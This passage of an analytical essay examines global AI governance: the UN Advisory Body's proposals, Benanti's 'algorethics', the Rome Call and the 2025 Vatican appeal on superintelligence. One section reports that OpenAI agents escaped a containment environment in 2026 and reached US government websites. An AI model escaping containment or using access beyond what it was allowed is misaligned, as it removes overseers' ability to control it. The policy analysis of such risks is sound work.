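| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |

Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven. These are the members of the G7, and because the sample included a G7 statement, no other country could have been party to them all. The sample also left out purely regional efforts and the UN's own, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The figure of 118 is still striking, but it measures exclusion only from the efforts in the sample, and some news reports wrongly implied that it covered every conversation about AI.

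The members thought exclusion made the rules worse as well as less fair. Countries that had no part in an agreement have less reason to follow it, and they may notice threats that like-minded governments miss. The main initiatives had paid relatively little attention to several subjects that matter to the excluded regions, including access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict.

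Dad's work suggests that counting how many governments take part is not enough. Pakistan's 2016 law on electronic crimes made it an offence to share intimate images without consent, but her foundation opposed other parts of the law as a threat to free speech. A woman who needs protection from harassers may also need it from her own government. The UN's Global Dialogue gives every country what Guterres called "a seat at the table of AI", but it can't ensure that a country's representative has ever spoken to someone who called Dad's helpline.

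### Dhar and capacity outside the companies

A seat is also of limited use to a country that can't build or test AI. Dhar, who trained as a computer scientist and a lawyer, argues that charities, universities and public bodies should be able to make AI for public purposes instead of only buying what companies sell. He runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, whose money comes from the founder of a technology publishing company. It gave about $73.5 million in grants in 2024, a large sum for a charity but about a fortieth of the $3 billion Guterres wants for a global fund.

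Three of the final report's recommendations follow similar reasoning. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI noted that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. It added in a footnote that most of those clusters lacked the right chips and were of limited use for advanced AI, which weakens the figure. The members wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide" but did not promise to close it, since even rich countries and companies were struggling to get enough computing power.

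**The capacity network** would link training centres, ideally one or two in each region, so that researchers could take turns using computers that might otherwise stand idle. The members compared it to a dispersed version of CERN, the European physics laboratory where countries pool money and equipment. Its training would combine AI with fields such as public health and build safety testing into practical projects.

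**The global fund** would pay for what the market neglects. The members' examples were small and medium-sized models, such as one to train farmers in their own language, and carefully checked datasets for development work. Users would pay reasonable fees towards running costs.

**The data framework** responds to what the members called a "wild west", in which developers grab data or sign exclusive deals for it. It would offer model contracts and common principles without creating new legal rights. One of its tools is the data trust, through which people pool their data and let trustees control access on terms they set. A community whose language hardly appears in existing datasets could use a trust to help train a better model without giving its data away.

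Such plans reduce dependence on AI companies less than they appear to. The members expected the fund to accept computing time, models and data from private firms at below-market prices. A company that donates them gains future customers, and it can stop donating. Philanthropy also has ties to AI companies. Dhar, for example, has co-chaired a World Economic Forum alliance on AI with the chief executive of IBM.

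Foundations are also hard to hold accountable. In the United States, they must publish their grants and generally spend about 5% of their assets each year, and state attorneys general can act against misuse. But voters can't remove a foundation's president, patients at Kenyan clinics have nobody to complain to if a foundation funds the wrong kind of AI for them, and organisations that depend on a foundation's grants have good reason not to criticise it.

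This is a reason to prefer the fund that the members designed, whose board would include governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies. Dhar's foundation could influence that board's decisions without controlling them. Such a board would probably be slower, though, and by September 2026 the fund was still a proposal, while the foundation had been making grants for years.

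### Why the members did not recommend an agency

None of these measures would allow anyone to inspect an AI company. Guterres said in 2023 that he would react favourably to a new UN agency and suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. Some respondents to the Advisory Body's consultation wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The members proposed a small office in the UN Secretariat instead.

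The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI argued that nobody had yet made the case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also argued that governments would first have to accept treaty obligations for an inspector to check them against. The members limited themselves to what the UN could realistically do within a year.

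They also doubted the comparison with nuclear power. IAEA inspectors can track specific materials that are hard to hide and that states largely control. AI has no equivalent of uranium, private companies build much of it, and weapons based on it may be cheap and easy to conceal. Bremmer and Suleyman had made much the same objection, though they still thought inspectors could monitor chips and data centres.

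The members knew that these were mostly arguments about what governments would accept in 2024. They wrote that if the risks became more acute, their calculations "may change" in the summary and "will change" in the main text. At the launch, Amandeep Singh Gill, then the UN's technology envoy, told reporters that the report was "not saying that we would never need something like that". The members also sketched what an agency might do, including investigating incidents, verifying compliance and coordinating emergency responses.

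### Whether 2026 crossed the thresholds

The members said three developments could justify starting a formal process: the prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems", the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence".

On a plain reading, events in 2026 met the first threshold, which requires only the *prospect* of uncontainable AI. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment designed to contain them, and Görgen adds that the company's agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The UN's own scientific panel had warned in July that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. That makes it hard to treat the escapes as ordinary security lapses, though a sceptic could blame poor containment rather than uncontainable AI.

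The incidents did not meet the second threshold, since investigators traced the agents to a known company. The third is harder to judge because the members gave no test for superintelligence and said only that the systems of 2024 did not show it. Segal defines it as AI that surpasses human intelligence in all fields and writes that it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving with scale, as many leaders of AI laboratories expect.

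However, crossing a threshold triggers nothing automatically, because only member states can begin a formal process. The members warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might make any response too late. They proposed having the scientific panel watch for threats and letting governments share reports of serious incidents through the policy dialogue. This sharing would be voluntary, which is a serious gap when the company responsible may not know what its agents have done.

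Guterres has gone further than the text he commissioned. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, he said that people alive today might be "the last generation able to set the terms" on which humans and machines coexist, as The Stack (2026) reported. He also asked for globally harmonised rules, particularly to protect children, according to Miami Herald's *UN's Guterres warns AI outpacing oversight, urges global rules to protect children* (2026). In Barbados on 23 November, he went further still and called for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight of it.

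Independent oversight would need at least some of the powers that the members had set aside in 2024. Governments could agree on principles in a year, but binding limits usually take much longer. The members gave the example of chemical weapons, which were not fully banned until 1993, 94 years after the first Hague Convention in 1899. China aims to build alternative institutions for governing AI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Wyckoff, 2026). If it succeeds, Guterres's framework may have to compete with China's for member countries.

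## Human dignity and digital culture: Benanti and Harfoush

Treaties, inspectors and funding boards act on AI from outside. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who first studied mechanical engineering, also wants moral limits built into AI systems themselves. Rahaf Harfoush studies how digital tools change the habits and beliefs of the people who use them.

### What algorethics asks of a designer

Benanti calls his approach algorethics, from "algorithm" and "ethics". In *Algor-Ethics*, a talk in Rome, Benanti (2018) proposed a universal language that would make moral values intelligible to machines. He said in a later keynote, quoted in FAO's *AI Ethics*, that this is needed because algorithms work on numbers, ethics deals with moral values, and somebody has to translate one into the other.

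Benanti's examples are machines that can refuse a person a bank loan or affect a trial. In the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*, he said that such a machine must not only execute code but also "understand" human values in a computable form. "Understand" is a loose word here, since a program can obey a numerical limit without understanding anything. He was more careful in the keynote, where he said that the human being is the true expert on values and their bearer.

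Benanti's texts say more about aims than methods. Read together with the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), a statement of principles launched at the Vatican, they imply roughly this sequence:

1. Before writing any code, the designers settle what the system is for and whom it could harm.
2. They turn each value into something a computer can check. A bank might set a maximum gap between the approval rates of equally reliable borrowers from different groups.
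3. They make the system explain its decisions, including the purpose behind them. The Rome Call describes this as a "duty of explanation".
4. A person stays responsible for the result.

Algorethics is meant to work inside a product as it makes decisions, unlike a code of conduct, which guides a company's staff, or a law, which sets duties and punishes those who break them. But algorethics has no penalties of its own, and a company that finds a limit expensive can remove it in the next update. It therefore needs legal backing. The Rome Call accepts this "in some cases" and gives facial recognition as an example of a technology that needs new regulation.

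Benanti doesn't think careful design is enough either. In *The urgency of an algorethics*, Benanti (2023) wrote that designing a weapon well doesn't make it less dangerous. Knowing what a car's brakes look like doesn't tell the driver where to go, and he thinks the destination is the more important question. In a newspaper article the next year, Benanti (2024) wrote that an ethical approach to technology means asking what form of power an innovation brings into society.

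Algorethics therefore combines computable limits in the machine with a public argument about the machine's purpose, which nobody can compute. The word has also become vaguer with use. Pope Francis took it to mean "ethical reflection on the use of algorithms", which would cover almost any discussion of the subject.

### One bed and six patients

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed, six patients who need it and an algorithm that ranks them. The designers could rank patients by their chance of survival, but that may count against people with chronic illnesses. Ranking by the years of life patients would gain favours the young, and ranking by how soon they would die without the bed may give it to someone who would die even with it.

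All three rules are easy to compute. Algorethics would require the hospital to choose one openly, check it for bias, explain the result to families and keep a doctor in charge. These steps would improve on a secret formula, but they don't determine which rule the hospital should choose. The equal dignity of every patient rules out ranking by wealth, but it doesn't settle the choice between survival and urgency. Benanti might not object, since he says religions should bring wisdom to such questions rather than ready-made answers.

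The doctor's role is also weaker than it sounds. A doctor with ten minutes to decide may just follow the algorithm's list, in which case the algorithm in effect determines the outcome.

A system that selects military targets is a harder case still. Its designers could forbid it to fire on hospitals, or make it stop when the estimated chance of hitting a civilian passes a threshold. But whoever sets that threshold decides how many mistaken deaths are acceptable. Benanti's remark about well-designed weapons suggests that better design can't solve this problem.

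In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) of May 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote that moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation" and that nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to AI, as quoted in PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*. Algorethics, which starts from the idea that moral values can be made computable, is compatible with this position only if the computed limits restrict what a machine may do and a person still makes the judgment.

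### The Rome Call and the problem of voluntary promises

The Rome Call dates from 28 February 2020. Rome Call (2024) lists its first signatories as Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia of the Pontifical Academy for Life, Brad Smith of Microsoft, John Kelly of IBM, Qu Dongyu of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Paola Pisano, Italy's innovation minister. In January 2023 Jewish and Muslim representatives joined them at a ceremony in the Vatican, where Pope Francis greeted Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, according to L'Osservatore Romano (2023).

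The six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Their wording has become stricter: the 2020 version required AI systems to be explainable "in principle", whereas Rome Call's *The Call* requires them to be "understandable to all", and signatories commit to comply. No company that sells advanced AI models can keep that promise if it is taken literally, because nobody fully understands how those models work.

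Critics of such documents object that voluntary principles bind nobody, and the Rome Call's conditions for joining support this objection. Rome Call's *Join Us* requires organisations to make concrete commitments, promote the principles, report on their actions and publicise the Call. It mentions no inspections or penalties. Applicants must not have acted against the principles, but the conditions don't say who checks. Companies give up little in return for a public association with the Vatican.

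Benanti's replies concede much of this. In 2023 he described the Call as a "public space" where questions about the purpose of technology could be heard, which claims much less than control over anyone. He went further in a June 2026 article for Nature, calling AI self-regulation "more an abdication of responsibility than governance", according to Zeale's *Nature op-ed*. He was writing about the approach common in the United States, not the Rome Call, but the criticism applies to any company that treats its signature as a substitute for regulation.

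This position is reasonable if the Call is a first step. It gave executives, officials and clergy a shared vocabulary before most governments had any law on AI. It is much harder to show whether the Call changed any products, since the companies report on themselves.

### Advice to Rome

Benanti advised Pope Francis on AI and has also worked for the Italian state. He served on a task force that assisted the Agency for Digital Italy, and Zeale describes him as chair of the government's commission on AI and information. Private advice leaves few public records, so attributing a pope's words to him is no easier than attributing sentences in the UN report to him. One exception is the word "algorethics", which Francis adopted from him.

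The Vatican's position has become more concrete over time. The Star's *To understand Pope Leo’s efforts on AI, look at the man* (2026) reports that church leaders under Francis met technology executives regularly in the "Minerva Dialogues", and that in 2024 Francis urged the G7 leaders to regulate AI and called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In July 2025, Leo told the AI for Good summit that responsibility begins with those who develop and manage AI, but that users share it, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV* (2025).

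At the launch of the encyclical, he warned of algorithms that may deny people health care, work or security, according to The Catholic Herald (2026). Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) reported in *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death'* that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended. The Vatican evidently shares Bremmer's view that the companies should be included in discussions of AI.

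In Nature, Benanti told scientists to take the encyclical seriously even though the pope has no legal power over AI. He reads it as mainly about who governs AI and for whose benefit. He considers it a political matter that a few private companies decide how systems used by billions of people will reason and whose values they will contain. His focus has shifted somewhat from the design of AI systems, where algorethics began.

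### Who signed the 2025 appeal

On 12 September 2025, a group of experts meeting at the Vatican issued *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to Pope Leo and world leaders. One published version lists no names, but a repost, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), lists 18 drafters, including Benanti, as scientific coordinator, and Abeba Birhane. It says three more people "also signed", including Maria Ressa, who is now on the UN's scientific panel.

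Two other sources confirm Birhane's part. *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025), a newsletter account by one of the drafters, places her and Benanti at the same table. In *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (Trinity College Dublin, 2025), she calls it "the Declaration we produced". The Mexican lawyer Jimena Viveros, a third member of the UN Advisory Body, was also a drafter, as was Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, was not a drafter.

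The drafters wrote that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence until two conditions are met:

- There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
- The public has given clear and broad consent.

The first condition reappeared almost word for word six weeks later in the Future of Life Institute's statement, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Benanti signed that statement too, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

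It is surprising that Birhane signed such a clause, given her view that talk of extinction serves the companies. But the appeal never mentions extinction. It opens with harm that AI is already causing, and the drafters attributed the word "superintelligence" to "many in the AI research community". According to LeggeZero, they debated what the term meant. They also ruled out legal personhood and rights for AI, a position Birhane had defended in her own work. In her comments for Trinity College Dublin, she stressed mass surveillance and the use of AI in genocide, and didn't mention superintelligence. She may have accepted the clause because she supported the rest of the appeal, or because banning a technology doesn't promote it.

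The clause marks a change of emphasis for Benanti. In Roland Berger's *The Pope’s AI guru on the human impact of tech*, he answered a question about existential risks by comparing AI to a club, which people can use as a tool or a weapon. That comparison doesn't cover loss of control, because a club can't escape its owner. The drafters kept the idea of AI as a tool but concluded that people must not build a system they can't control.

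They also wanted a binding treaty, an independent institution with enforcement powers, and a right to live free of AI. LeggeZero suggests IAEA-style inspections of large AI laboratories, which would go well beyond what the UN Advisory Body had recommended.

Another clause forbids AI from making life-or-death decisions, including in health care. LeggeZero interprets this as a ban on an algorithm deciding a patient's treatment on its own. On that reading, the hospital with one bed could keep its ranking as long as a doctor approved it, so formal compliance would be easy.

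### Harfoush and the culture around the machine

Anthropologists study how groups live, what they believe and which behaviour they reward. A digital anthropologist studies the same things in life with technology, such as what employers expect of their staff once everyone can answer messages at midnight.

Harfoush worked on Barack Obama's new media team in 2008 and later directed the Red Thread Institute of Digital Culture. In her book *Hustle and Float* (2019), she argues that companies applied factory ideas of productivity to creative work, which also needs rest and time without visible output. As a result, she says, people come to treat exhaustion as proof of their worth. If she is right, a tool that halves the time a task takes won't necessarily give workers more free time, because employers who share these beliefs will ask for twice as much work.

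That argument is about work and doesn't commit her to any particular way of governing AI. Her UN biography lists experience closer to policy, including France's National Digital Council, a commission on technology and democracy under Emmanuel Macron, and consulting for UNESCO on AI and gender inequality. But it doesn't describe her opinions, so any comparison with the final report has to rely more on her field than on her stated views.

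### Weapons and personalised AI in the final report

The Advisory Body held a "faith-based" deep dive on 1 May 2024, but the entry in its list doesn't show whether Benanti took part or what he contributed. The closest match with his views is the passage on weapons, where the Body wrote that, on legal and moral grounds, "kill decisions should not be automated". It wanted clear red lines against unlawful uses, including letting AI select and engage targets by itself. It noted that 120 states supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons and urged governments to finish negotiating one by 2026. Volker Türk was still calling for a ban in September of that year.

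Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross shared Benanti's position. The UN members' ban applies only to killing, which makes the passage narrower than the Vatican texts. Leo's ban covers every irreversible decision, and the 2025 appeal names courts, borders and hospitals.

According to a box on AI's social effects, some Advisory Body members thought that AI trained on a person's own data could become that person's main conversation partner and link to the world. They saw this as a possible "inflection point for human beings". The box gives the example of an endless stream of video made to suit one viewer's tastes, and lists isolation, addiction and loss of human agency among the possible results.

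No source names these members. The subject fits Harfoush's field and Benanti's theory of language. He regards language as a technology that changes its users, and argues that printing led Europeans to see the world as quantities, though he also says this change had been under way for centuries. Now that computers produce language, he thinks that whoever manages it can "control people and their destinies". His worry doesn't depend on the history, because a companion that has learned one person's habits and talks to them all day could influence them more than a printed book could.

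The members complained that existing rules deal with risks to individuals and neglect society as a whole. They suggested that governments spend more on libraries, sports facilities and the arts, and that companies leave out addictive personalised features from the start. The second proposal is close to algorethics and has the same weakness if it remains voluntary, because those features keep customers coming back. In the same box, the members wrote that companies' voluntary commitments on deepfakes were not enough and asked for binding ones, but they did not ask for binding commitments on addictive design.
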